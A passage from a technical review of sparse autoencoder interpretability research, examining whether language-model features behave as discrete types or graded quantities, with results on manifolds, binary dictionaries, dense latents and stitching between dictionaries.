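Small steps along the curve are therefore proportional to small steps in value, so distances along the whole curve are proportional to distances within the concept. This holds even where the curve bends so much that straight-line distances are not proportional. The theorem does not apply to a feature made of separate categories, because no path connects them.

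Modell and colleagues also suggest why a network would represent a one-dimensional quantity as a curve in extra dimensions. If the years lay on a straight line, a linear readout could separate late years from early ones but could not pick out the 1940s, because one cut cannot separate the middle of a line from both ends. Bending the line lets a single cut isolate the middle. More generally, $p + 2$ dimensions are enough for a curve from which a linear readout can recover every polynomial up to degree $p$. Bending also makes it easy for an SAE latent to isolate one stretch of the curve.

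### Categories as the corners of a solid

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reach a much more discrete result, though only for the last step of a language model. There the logit of each token $y$ is the dot product of the final activation with a vector $\gamma(y)$ that belongs to the token. They look for a vector $\ell$ that stands for "animal", and require that adding it to the activation makes animal words more likely without changing the balance among them. Adding $\alpha\ell$ multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

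$$e^{\alpha\,\ell \cdot (\gamma(\text{dog}) - \gamma(\text{cat}))}$$

The odds stay the same only if both words have the same dot product with $\ell$. So if a perfect animal vector exists, all animal words have the same dot product with it, which makes "cat" exactly as much an animal word as "dog". With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero.

A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} then becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid with one corner for each member, in this case a tetrahedron. Hierarchy produces right angles because mammal words and bird words have the same dot product with the animal vector, so the direction from "bird" to "mammal" is perpendicular to that vector.

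The requirement rules out degrees of membership, so the theorem cannot show that a real model lacks them. That depends on how closely real models meet the requirement, and Park and colleagues expected some scatter. They tested 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, on Google's small model Gemma-2B. For each category, they estimated a vector from some of its words and projected the rest onto it. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out nouns scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the token vectors among the words.

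*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the polytopes and right angles would appear trivially in high-dimensional spaces. This is clear for the polytopes, since four random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions also form the corners of a tetrahedron. The held-out projections are stronger evidence, because shuffled vectors in the same space fail the test.

We can still conclude little about SAE latents from this result. The token vectors come from a vocabulary that is already discrete, and Park and colleagues do not address the internal activations on which most SAEs train. There is also no boundary between the corners. The logits are linear in the activation at this last step, so the difference between any two logits changes at a constant rate along the straight path from "mammal" to "bird". Any near-discrete handling of the two categories would have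 to happen in earlier layers.

### Every latent already marks a region

A ReLU latent with encoder direction $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ is active when $w_i \cdot x + b_i > 0$, which has the same form as a linear probe. Its region is therefore a half-space, meaning all the points on one side of a hyperplane. A JumpReLU latent's region is also a half-space, because the threshold only shifts the hyperplane.

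Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the pre-activations of the other latents. A set $M$ of $K$ latents is active where each member's pre-activation is at least as large as that of every latent outside $M$. With $N$ latents, that makes $K(N-K)$ comparisons. Each comparison is again a flat cut, so the activations that satisfy them all form a flat-sided piece of the space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that without biases each piece is an unbounded pyramid with its tip at the origin. A latent's region is the union of the pieces for all the sets that include it. In the earlier dictionary of five latents with $K = 2$, six cuts define each piece, and latent 1 is active on up to four pieces, one for each other latent that can be active with it.

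Every latent marks a region of activation space, whether or not the model has types. The dispute is about whether the region's boundary and interior matter to the model. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a hyperplane, and its activation is proportional to the distance from that hyperplane. Later layers should ignore this distance if the feature is an explicit type and use it if the feature is a graded quantity. If they treat a continuous space in a near-discrete way, their boundary need not match the SAE's. JumpReLU and TopK latents jump from zero to a positive value at the edge of their regions, but this jump comes from the SAE's activation rule.

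### How many types a circle seems to have

Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with no gaps and no preferred points. An SAE covers it with $N$ evenly spaced decoder directions and may use one latent at a time. For a point at angle $\varphi$ from the nearest direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$, and the remaining squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle ranges from $-a$ to $a$, with $a = \pi/N$, so the mean squared error is

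$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin 2a}{4a}$$

| Latents | Arc covered by each | Mean squared error, one active | Mean total activation, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 7 | 51° | 0.064 | 1.073 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.0057 | 1.006 |
| 70 | 5° | 0.0007 | 1.0007 |

Every point on the circle has a squared length of 1, so seven latents capture about 94% of the variance and seventy capture 99.9%. In a large dictionary, ten times as many latents cut the error by a factor of about a hundred. Each latent is active on only one stretch of the circle, and a person could easily label it. But the researcher chose the number of latents, and nothing on the circle corresponds to that number.

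If two neighbouring latents can be active together, the reconstruction can be exact, because any point between two directions less than 180° apart is a sum of positive amounts of both. An encoder with one linear step can usually only approximate these amounts, but a plain ReLU computes them exactly when there are four directions spaced 90° apart. Using more than four latents would then not improve reconstruction.

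The L1 penalty does favor adding latents, even when reconstruction is already perfect. If $\varphi$ is now the angle from the midpoint between the two directions, the two activations add up to $\cos\varphi/\cos a$, which averages $(\tan a)/a$ over the arc. This average falls from 1.273 with four latents to almost exactly 1 with seventy (last column of the table). A continuum can therefore yield as many apparent types as the dictionary size and the sparsity rule allow.

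### Each SAE design suits one geometry

The circle produces tidy latents without having any types. Data that has types can also fail to produce tidy latents, as Hindupur and colleagues showed with an artificial example. They placed six compact clusters of points in a plane, one every 60° around the centre, at distances that alternated between 1 and 3. The three outer clusters form a triangle around the three inner ones. No straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the others, because any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one corner of the triangle.

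F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when a latent matches a cluster perfectly. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster, but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. The inner cluster was as discrete as the outer one, but a half-space could not isolate it because of its position. So if an SAE lacks a clean latent for plural nouns, the model may still have that type.

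TopK has a different weakness because it always activates the same number of latents. In a second experiment, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $K$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs adjusted how many latents they used. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no design is neutral, because each finds the concepts whose layout fits the regions where its latents can be active.

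SpaDE gives every latent a prototype, a point in activation space, and computes activations from the squared distances between $x$ and the prototypes. The activations are never negative and always add up to 1. Each latent is active in a region near its prototype, and that region can fit a cluster that no single hyperplane could isolate. Because the activations add up to 1, the reconstruction stays inside a bounded solid, whereas an ordinary SAE's sums of directions fill an unbounded cone. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes these as the two ways to define a concept, as a direction or as points. Mixtures of Gaussian regions are closer to defining concepts as points, since they also divide the space by location.

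SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. It also did well in a more relevant case, a two-layer transformer that Hindupur and colleagues trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Parts of speech are exact types in such a grammar, and they appeared as clusters in the model's activations. SpaDE's best latents matched them perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, even at their best settings. This is decent evidence that a model can represent grammatical types as clusters that a standard SAE describes badly. However, the model was small, its language was artificial, and the clusters might partly reflect the vocabulary.

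SpaDE does not settle whether a cluster is a type either. On the artificial data it sometimes split a single cluster into smaller ones, and its prototypes could fall just as arbitrarily on a circle with no gaps. Hindupur and colleagues also considered only concepts that exclude one another, unlike "plural" and "animal", which can both apply to the same word.

### When manifolds use up the dictionary

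Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what happens when a dictionary has to cover manifolds and discrete features together. They treat training as a budget problem. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$, and covering it with $n_i$ latents leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$. With $N$ latents to share out, training has to minimise

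$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

For an on/off feature, the first latent removes all the reconstruction error and a second adds nothing. If all features are like this, the best allocation gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, and a larger dictionary simply reaches rarer ones. On a manifold, extra latents can go on reducing the loss. Suppose the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. There are two regimes:

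- If $\beta > \alpha$, extra latents on a common manifold soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features discovered grows in proportion to $N$.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because common manifolds keep absorbing latents that could have gone to rarer features.

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large would capture only about four times as many features. One simulation combined a single common manifold with a long list of discrete features. A dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, and about 97% of the latents were slices of the manifold. Most latents could therefore be pieces of a continuum even in a model whose features are mostly discrete.

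Whether real SAEs are in this regime depends largely on the shape of the manifolds. ReLU SAEs trained on a circle tiled it, and the loss kept falling up to dozens of latents, much as the last column of the table suggests. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling past 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension (four for a circle), one for each end of each axis.

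The half-space derivation probably explains the levelling-off, which Michaud and colleagues found with both ReLU and JumpReLU. No fixed cut isolates the same range of angles at every strength (distance from the centre). A cut at distance 0.9 from the centre isolates an arc of 52° on a circle of radius 1 and 127° at radius 2, but misses the circle entirely at radius 0.5. A TopK latent without biases covers the same angles at every distance, so this problem would not prevent it from tiling.

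They regard the levelling-off as probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime, but leave the question open because they could not measure $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in a real model. In one attempt, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, where latent frequencies fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their own formula, however, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put it outside the range the model covers. The estimate is also valid only if each feature has one latent, which is the point in doubt.

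They also looked for crowding directly, since latents that finely tile one manifold should have nearly identical decoder directions. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they examined more closely, each of those neighbours was dead. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but the test would miss coarser tiling. On a circle, it takes about 26 evenly spaced latents for neighbours to reach a cosine similarity of 0.97.

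### What recovery theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have proved that if a dictionary generated the data, sparse coding can recover it under certain conditions. These identifiability results are the best theoretical reason to take latents seriously as units of the model, but they all assume the direction model. A circle of data with no gaps has no such dictionary, yet an SAE trained on it still returns one, so a clean set of latents does not confirm that a dictionary generated the data.

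The classical theorems also make strong assumptions, typically that features occur independently and that their directions overlap little (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026, *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*). Language constantly violates the independence assumption. For example, a token that means Tuesday cannot also mean Wednesday, and it always means a weekday.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs fully recover the features under three conditions. The dictionary must have at least as many latents as there are features, no two feature directions may have a positive dot product, and features must be so rare that practically no activation contains more than one. The last two conditions are far from what researchers find in language models. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $2n$ directions without positive dot products, and superposition requires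 many more. Even the pentagon from "Toy Models of Superposition" violates this condition, since its neighbouring directions are 72° apart. As for rarity, the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had far more than one latent active on an average token.

The number of features is also unknown in practice. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that sufficiently sparse data still determine a minimal set of features if there are at least as many data points as features. In the earlier example of 100 nouns and one plural direction, the data could therefore determine the right 101 features even if the sparsity penalty led training towards 200 latents.

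The angles between latents depend partly on the design of the SAE. Costa and Tolooshams analysed an SAE without biases whose encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions, and found that training pushes latents towards right angles if they are active together. On the circle, this would favour four perpendicular latents over a fine tiling. Biases and separate encoder weights weaken this effect, so latents with overlapping directions can stay active together. SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, behaved as the analysis predicts. Two SAEs could therefore place their weekday latents at different angles even if the model represents weekdays in the same way.

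## Measurements of activation strength: on or off, or graded

If a latent works as an explicit type, the strength of its activation should give no information beyond the fact that it is active. But Templeton and colleagues found that a latent's weaker activations often fit its label less well. For example, one latent in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) is active inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range, but in a wide range of text unrelated to code in the bottom 30%.

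### What a weak activation could mean

Weak activations may be interference, in which case a higher threshold would remove them and leave a clean type. They may also reflect partial membership, as when the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds weakly to other bridges. Or the latent may respond to two unrelated things, one more strongly than the other.

One test of whether weak activations are pure interference is to delete them and see whether the language model gets worse. A reader's comment under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports that removing small activations raises the loss, though less than removing large ones does. This is only weak evidence against pure interference, because the comment gives no figures and a smaller activation changes the reconstruction less whatever it means. The commenter also points out that weak activations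 can matter in combination. A latent in a later layer might respond to a strong Golden Gate activation, or to a weak one together with weak positive sentiment.

Activation strength can be hard to interpret even when it clearly matters. A 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, treats scaling as intensity, so a longer vector means more of the same feature. But a latent that covers one stretch of a curve activates most strongly near the middle of it, so a weaker activation can mean a different value rather than less of the same one.

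### Forcing every strength to 0 or 1

Quirke and colleagues took the strengths away altogether. They added one step to a TopK dictionary, which turns every positive activation that survives the TopK rule into 1 and everything else into 0:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent now adds either its full decoder vector or nothing. The jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a sigmoid instead. The dictionary can adapt to this restriction during training, which it cannot do when the strengths of a finished SAE are set to fixed values. The experiment therefore tests whether a good on/off dictionary exists, not whether the strengths in an ordinary one matter.

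Quirke and colleagues used the language models SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. They trained some binary SAEs but concentrated on skip-transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input, and a skip-transcoder adds a linear path from input to output. That path can carry graded information around the binary latents, so only the latents are on/off in these experiments.

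Meta's language model Llama 3.1 scored the latents. It wrote a label for each latent from 40 passages covering its range of activation strengths, then used the label to judge 50 new passages on which the latent was active and 50 random ones on which it was not. In the main version of the test, called fuzzing, each passage has a highlighted token and Llama decides whether the latent responds to it. On SmolLM2-135M, binary latents matched or beat ordinary ones in F1 at every layer and every $K$ tested, as long as each latent counted equally.

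Binary dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary ones, and the model's loss rose more when they replaced part of the model. Some binary latents were also active unusually often. In layer 9, the most frequent one was active on more than half of all tokens, with no recognisable pattern, whereas no ordinary latent was active on more than 10%. Such latents strongly affect average interpretability if each latent is weighted by how often it is active. One that is active on half of all tokens then counts as much as 500 latents that are each active on one token in a thousand. With this weighting, binary latents were often less interpretable than ordinary ones.

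That reversal did not happen in the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Without the weighting, its binary latents scored 0.880 in fuzzing and its ordinary latents scored 0.779. With the weighting, the scores were 0.801 and 0.658. These results come from a single training run, whereas those for the small model are averages of three. Still, the evidence that frequent latents cancel out the gain in interpretability comes from the small model, which has 135 million parameters.

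Quirke and colleagues also used sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier given only a few latents can recognise labelled concepts. The table gives the scores for SmolLM2-135M, and higher scores are better. Fine-tuning means further training that brings the patched model's predictions closer to the original model's. The Gumbel version divides the latents into $K$ groups and allows at most one active latent per group.

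| Layer | Ordinary | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In the paper's table, binary latents lead in three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning, and trail only in layer 0. This only partly fits the paper's description of them as worse before fine-tuning and better after it. The three leads are each smaller than two standard errors before fine-tuning and larger than that afterward. So for the concepts in this test, knowing whether a latent is active seems to be enough, even though it is not enough to reconstruct the activations equally well. A model could well encode categories in which latents are active and other information in how strongly they activate.

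An on/off latent need not match a category. One binary latent, active on "search", "looking" and "quest", received perfect scores but missed several instances of "search" and "searching", some in passages where it was active elsewhere. These misses did not lower its scores because the test took its negative examples from random text.

### Whether the ambiguity moved elsewhere

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but say they can't prove, that the information usually found in weak activations has moved into the frequent latents. On this view, the tendency of neural activations to respond to several unrelated things can't be fully removed, and removing it in one place makes it reappear in another.

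The frequent latents seem to carry information. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary latents of one layer by interpretability, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and deleted one group at a time. Almost every group had the same effect on the loss, except for two very interpretable ones. But the experiment doesn't show that the information in weak activations comes from frequent latents.

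A continuous quantity would produce frequent binary latents even without any ambiguity. Suppose every activation contains some amount of a quantity that follows a bell curve, and one binary latent has to represent it. A latent that is active whenever the quantity is above average captures 64% of the variance and is active on half of all tokens, while one that is active only above two standard deviations captures 13%. TopK limits the number of active latents per token but not how often any one of them is active, so training would tend to split such a quantity at its average. People reading the passages would see no pattern, because text rarely shows whether a quantity is slightly above average. To decide between the two explanations, one could check whether a frequent binary latent follows a single direction in the activations or a mixture of many weak ones.

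Another experiment shows that on/off latents don't have to be active often. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also used latents that are either 0 or 1, but replaced TopK with a penalty on entropy across each batch of 512 activations. The penalty is high for latents that are on about half the time and low for those nearly always off or nearly always on. The scoring treats a latent as active when its value is unusual for that latent. On two small Llama models, the method avoided the long tail of frequently active latents found in ordinary SAEs.

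The binary method may still have moved the ambiguity from activation strengths to the meanings of the latents. It produced more active latents than a TopK SAE in four of the five layers tested, but their average interpretability was lower in all five. The gap was small in layer 5 of the 1-billion-parameter model (0.422 against 0.439) and larger in layer 14 (0.324 against 0.389). Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to their method finding complex features that are hard to put into words. They also note that it scores higher than the TopK SAE once some low-scoring latents are removed, but this is not very convincing, since dropping the worst latents would raise any method's average. On balance, the frequent latents look like a product of how Quirke and colleagues trained their dictionaries, but the trade-off between removing strengths and keeping latents interpretable appears in both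 studies.

### Dictionaries with a few levels of strength

Activation strength can also be limited to a set number of levels, a middle option between on/off and fully continuous. Quirke and colleagues describe work by Ayonrinde and colleagues, who rounded the strengths of a trained SAE to 8 bits, or 256 levels, to encode the data efficiently. This is based on description length, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines for SAEs as the number of bits needed to describe the latents. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, it takes 15 bits to name an active one and another 8 to give its strength. If latents were types, those 8 bits would be unnecessary. But 256 levels are so close to a continuum that the rounding is little evidence of how many levels the model needs.

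Cho and colleagues tried fewer levels. They combined groups of binary latents into a single number before decoding, so that two bits give the strengths 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These are the results for layer 11 of Llama 3.2 1B:

| Bits per strength | Levels | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 |
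| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 |

Going from two levels to four accounts for three quarters of the improvement in error. Some improvement was inevitable, because the number of bits grew while the number of decoder directions stayed the same. Cho and colleagues suggest that the number of active latents fell because a binary dictionary splits a continuous attribute, such as a colour value, into several latents, whereas with more levels a single latent can represent it. If so, about half of the apparent on/off features in this layer were pieces of graded ones. They also found that the number of binary latents grows with depth, and took this as a tentative sign that continuous features are more common in later layers.

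Codebook features force the language model itself to use on/off codes. As Quirke and colleagues describe it, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned a network with sparse binary bottlenecks inside its layers, and the resulting codes were highly interpretable and could be used to steer the model. This is good evidence that a language model can learn to work with discrete codes, but not that ordinary models do, since the bottlenecks required this one to use them.

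### Word order in the relative strength of two features

In some networks, a feature's activation strength carries information that is lost if one records only whether the feature is active. *Order by Scale* describes a small attention-only transformer that has to remember two items in order. The network encodes the order by adding the two items' vectors with different weights, rather than by using separate directions for "first" and "second".

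For example, let $a$ be the vector for "cat" and $b$ the vector for "dog", and suppose the first item gets twice the weight of the second. "Cat dog" is then $2a + b$, and "dog cat" is $a + 2b$. An ideal SAE has one latent for each animal, and both are active for either sequence, so a list of the active latents would lose the order. The latents' strengths preserve it, since they are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" in the first sequence and the reverse in the second.

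*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) trained SAEs on this kind of network. In one SAE, the strength of a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attends to the first input than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling this latent made the network swap 49.8% of all its outputs, and 77.8% of those for which the latent was active. If scaling means multiplying, it has no effect when the latent is zero, so the latent must have been active for about 64% of the outputs. The swaps show that the latent's strength has a causal effect on order, which the correlation alone could not show.

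The result rules out on/off strength for this latent, but the network may still treat order as discrete. There are only two possible orders, so later computation may depend only on which item has the greater weight, not on the size of the difference. Order would then be represented by a graded quantity with a boundary where the weights are equal.

A toy network with one task can show that a network could encode information in relative strength, but not that language models do. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* found a different solution in another small transformer, trained to answer questions like "Where does Alice live?" This transformer stores each fact with an address, roughly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, and finds the answer by matching addresses.

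Results on ordinary text also weakly suggest that knowing which latents are active is not enough. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reduced each activation to the set of its active latents, discarding their strengths. Clustering texts by these sets gave preliminary evidence that the sets are meaningful. But when the meaning of the texts was changed in controlled ways, the changes in the sets did not match the changes a person would see. One possible reason is that the strengths were discarded, and another is that SAE latents are unstable.

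### Categories that share a latent at different strengths

A latent that is active on both nouns and verbs would fail as a type if only presence counted. But if it is always at about 2 on verbs and about 6 on nouns, its strength separates them perfectly. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, built a score that gives credit for this. For each of $k$ categories, they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of a latent's strength on members of that category. With $M$ as the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ as entropy, the score is

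$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the latent's activations have the same distribution in every category and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The latent for nouns and verbs would score 1.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the hidden state of Gemma 2 2B with two of its SAEs. For parts of speech, the average score was 0.343 for the individual numbers in the hidden state, 0.539 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.600 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same for news topics, emotions, named entities and encyclopaedia entries. However, any latent that is active on only one category automatically scores 1. Larger dictionaries contain rarer latents, which are more likely to be active on only one category, sometimes by chance. The rise in the average could therefore come largely from whether latents are active on a category, rather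 than how strongly.

Their plots show that some latents shared by several news topics had clearly separate distributions of activation strength for each topic, while others had distributions that overlapped completely. Within a topic, the strengths roughly followed a bell curve. An on/off feature plus interference could produce this shape, so it doesn't count against discreteness within a topic.

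They then tried to erase one category from the model while leaving the others alone. Their method multiplies each strength by one minus the probability that it came from the target category. If a strength of 5 is three times as likely on nouns as on verbs, erasing nouns reduces it to a quarter of its value. In most cases, this partial suppression worked better than switching latents off completely. But another method, which turns each latent down by a fixed factor whatever its strength, also worked well on SAEs. Part of the benefit may therefore come from suppressing latents more gently rather than from using the information in their strengths.

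### Latents that are active on much of the text

Even ordinary SAEs have some "dense" latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and are hard to label. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem outside language, with almost no clearly interpretable latents in a high-frequency band of a model for biomolecules. If dense latents were artifacts of the SAE, they would not count against the view that features are discrete.

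In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the whole subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Both results held for two dictionary sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

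So dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, not from a tendency of SAEs to make some latents dense whatever the data. The test can't show what those directions contain. Cho and colleagues regard dense latents as several features merged into one, and the test can't rule this out, because removing a subspace would remove merged features too. The test also doesn't show that later layers use the directions.

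The geometry suggests graded quantities. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents for a quantity that can go either way from its midpoint. Sun and colleagues identified several such quantities:

- Position: some latents follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. This is a count, which the model needs at every token.
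- Confidence: some lie in directions with little direct effect on the next token's logits. Removing one such pair made the model's predictions less spread out, mainly by way of the step that rescales the activation.
- Current topic: in one text, a pair of latents switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair switched between healthcare and a press conference.

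The latents for the current topic fit neither picture well. Steering along a pair of these latents often moved the model's output towards the matching topic in the same text. A language model judge failed to classify the output in about 2% to 5% of cases when given examples from that text, and in 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. Such a pair may act like a pointer to whatever the text is about. That would make it discrete in a sense, but it cannot be a type because it has no fixed meaning.

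Not every dense latent is graded. Some correspond to parts of speech, which are so common that even a perfect on/off latent for one would be dense. Others raise or lower the logits of tokens that begin with a particular letter. For one of these, 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The position latents are therefore much better evidence for continuous features than density alone.

### Near-discrete states in a model of 3D shapes

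In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that activation strengths are effectively on/off, though for a model of 3D shapes rather than language. The model, Dora-VAE, compresses a shape into 4,096 short vectors and rebuilds the shape from them. They trained an SAE on these vectors with 512 latents, of which eight are active on average. Although position in space is continuous and three numbers can specify it, most latents were active in stripes along one axis, as if each represented being inside certain regions.

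They ran 848,000 tests on 53,000 objects to see how the model uses these latents. In each test, they removed a latent's contribution in steps of 5% and measured the error in the rebuilt shape. The error typically stayed almost flat, rose quickly over a short interval and flattened again. The rise was sharper for latents that mattered more to the shape. In one example, parts of the object vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding across the space.

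The stripes are weak evidence because an SAE cuts a continuous space into pieces even when the space has no boundaries. Dora-VAE also receives its coordinates as a positional encoding, typically a set of waves, which could produce stripes by itself. The S-shaped curves are better evidence because they show the network's response. But they support a boundary in the later computation, not strengths that take only two values, since a decoder that treats a continuous space in a near-discrete way would give the same curves.

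Two properties of Dora-VAE make it risky to expect the same in a language model. It adds random noise to its vectors during training, so the decoder learns to give the same output for slightly different inputs, which favours flat stretches. Language models normally train without this noise. Dora-VAE also describes a shape by whether each point in space is inside or outside it, so a smooth internal change can look sudden, much as a steady rise in a logit looks like a switch once it is converted to a probability.

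Miao and colleagues say that text and image models still need testing, but their result shows that continuous input does not guarantee a graded response.

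## Comparisons between dictionaries: whether the same units come back

If a latent stands for a type that the model has, a second SAE trained on the same model should find it too. Researchers check this by changing the dictionary size or the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of latents canonical if it is unique (every good dictionary has the same ones), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none divides into smaller parts). Their experiments suggest that SAEs don't find such a set.

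### Latents that split as the dictionary grows

Feature splitting appeared in the first dictionary studies. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, an encoding of arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents instead: one for the letters in such strings, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. A year later, by contrast, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

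The base64 latents split something the small dictionary already covered, while the latents for elements cover something new. The early papers had no way to measure how much of a larger dictionary was of each kind.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues measured it by stitching, which means inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The procedure has three steps:

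1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity is below a cutoff (0.7 for GPT-2, 0.4 for Gemma), the latent counts as novel. Otherwise it counts as a "reconstruction latent", which covers something the smaller SAE already represents.
2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. On average, the reconstruction error falls.
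3. Swap in the reconstruction latents and remove the old latents they resemble. Adding them without removing anything would represent the same information twice and usually increases the error.

Swapping also reduces the average number of active latents, because the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely. Leask and colleagues repeated the steps to move gradually from the dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

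One novel latent in the 1,536-latent dictionary is active on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the 768-latent dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When the latent is inactive, the smaller SAE's error is 2.70 and the larger one's is 2.23. When it is active, the errors are 3.29 and 2.52, so the gap widens from 0.48 to 0.77.

In that pair of dictionaries, 657 of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents were novel. The other 879 cover roughly what the smaller dictionary's 768 latents covered, so most of the added latents capture new information and relatively few divide existing information more finely. If the features were a list of unrelated on/off units, exactly half of the larger dictionary's latents would be novel, which is slightly more than observed. If the smaller dictionary had already covered everything and the larger one only divided it more finely,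 no latents would be novel.

The experiment is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. It doesn't show that any larger one is complete, and the error was still falling at 98,304 latents. The information a small dictionary misses also doesn't have to be a missing type. If the dictionary represented the curve of weekdays poorly around Sunday, adding a latent for that part of the curve would reduce the error, just as adding a new type would.

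Simple splitting can't explain why some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues attribute this overlap to the sparsity penalty, which can merge "blue" and "square" into one "blue square" latent, much as it can merge a noun with the plural direction.

### Taking the Einstein latent apart

If large dictionaries contain such combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, and an average of four were active for each direction.

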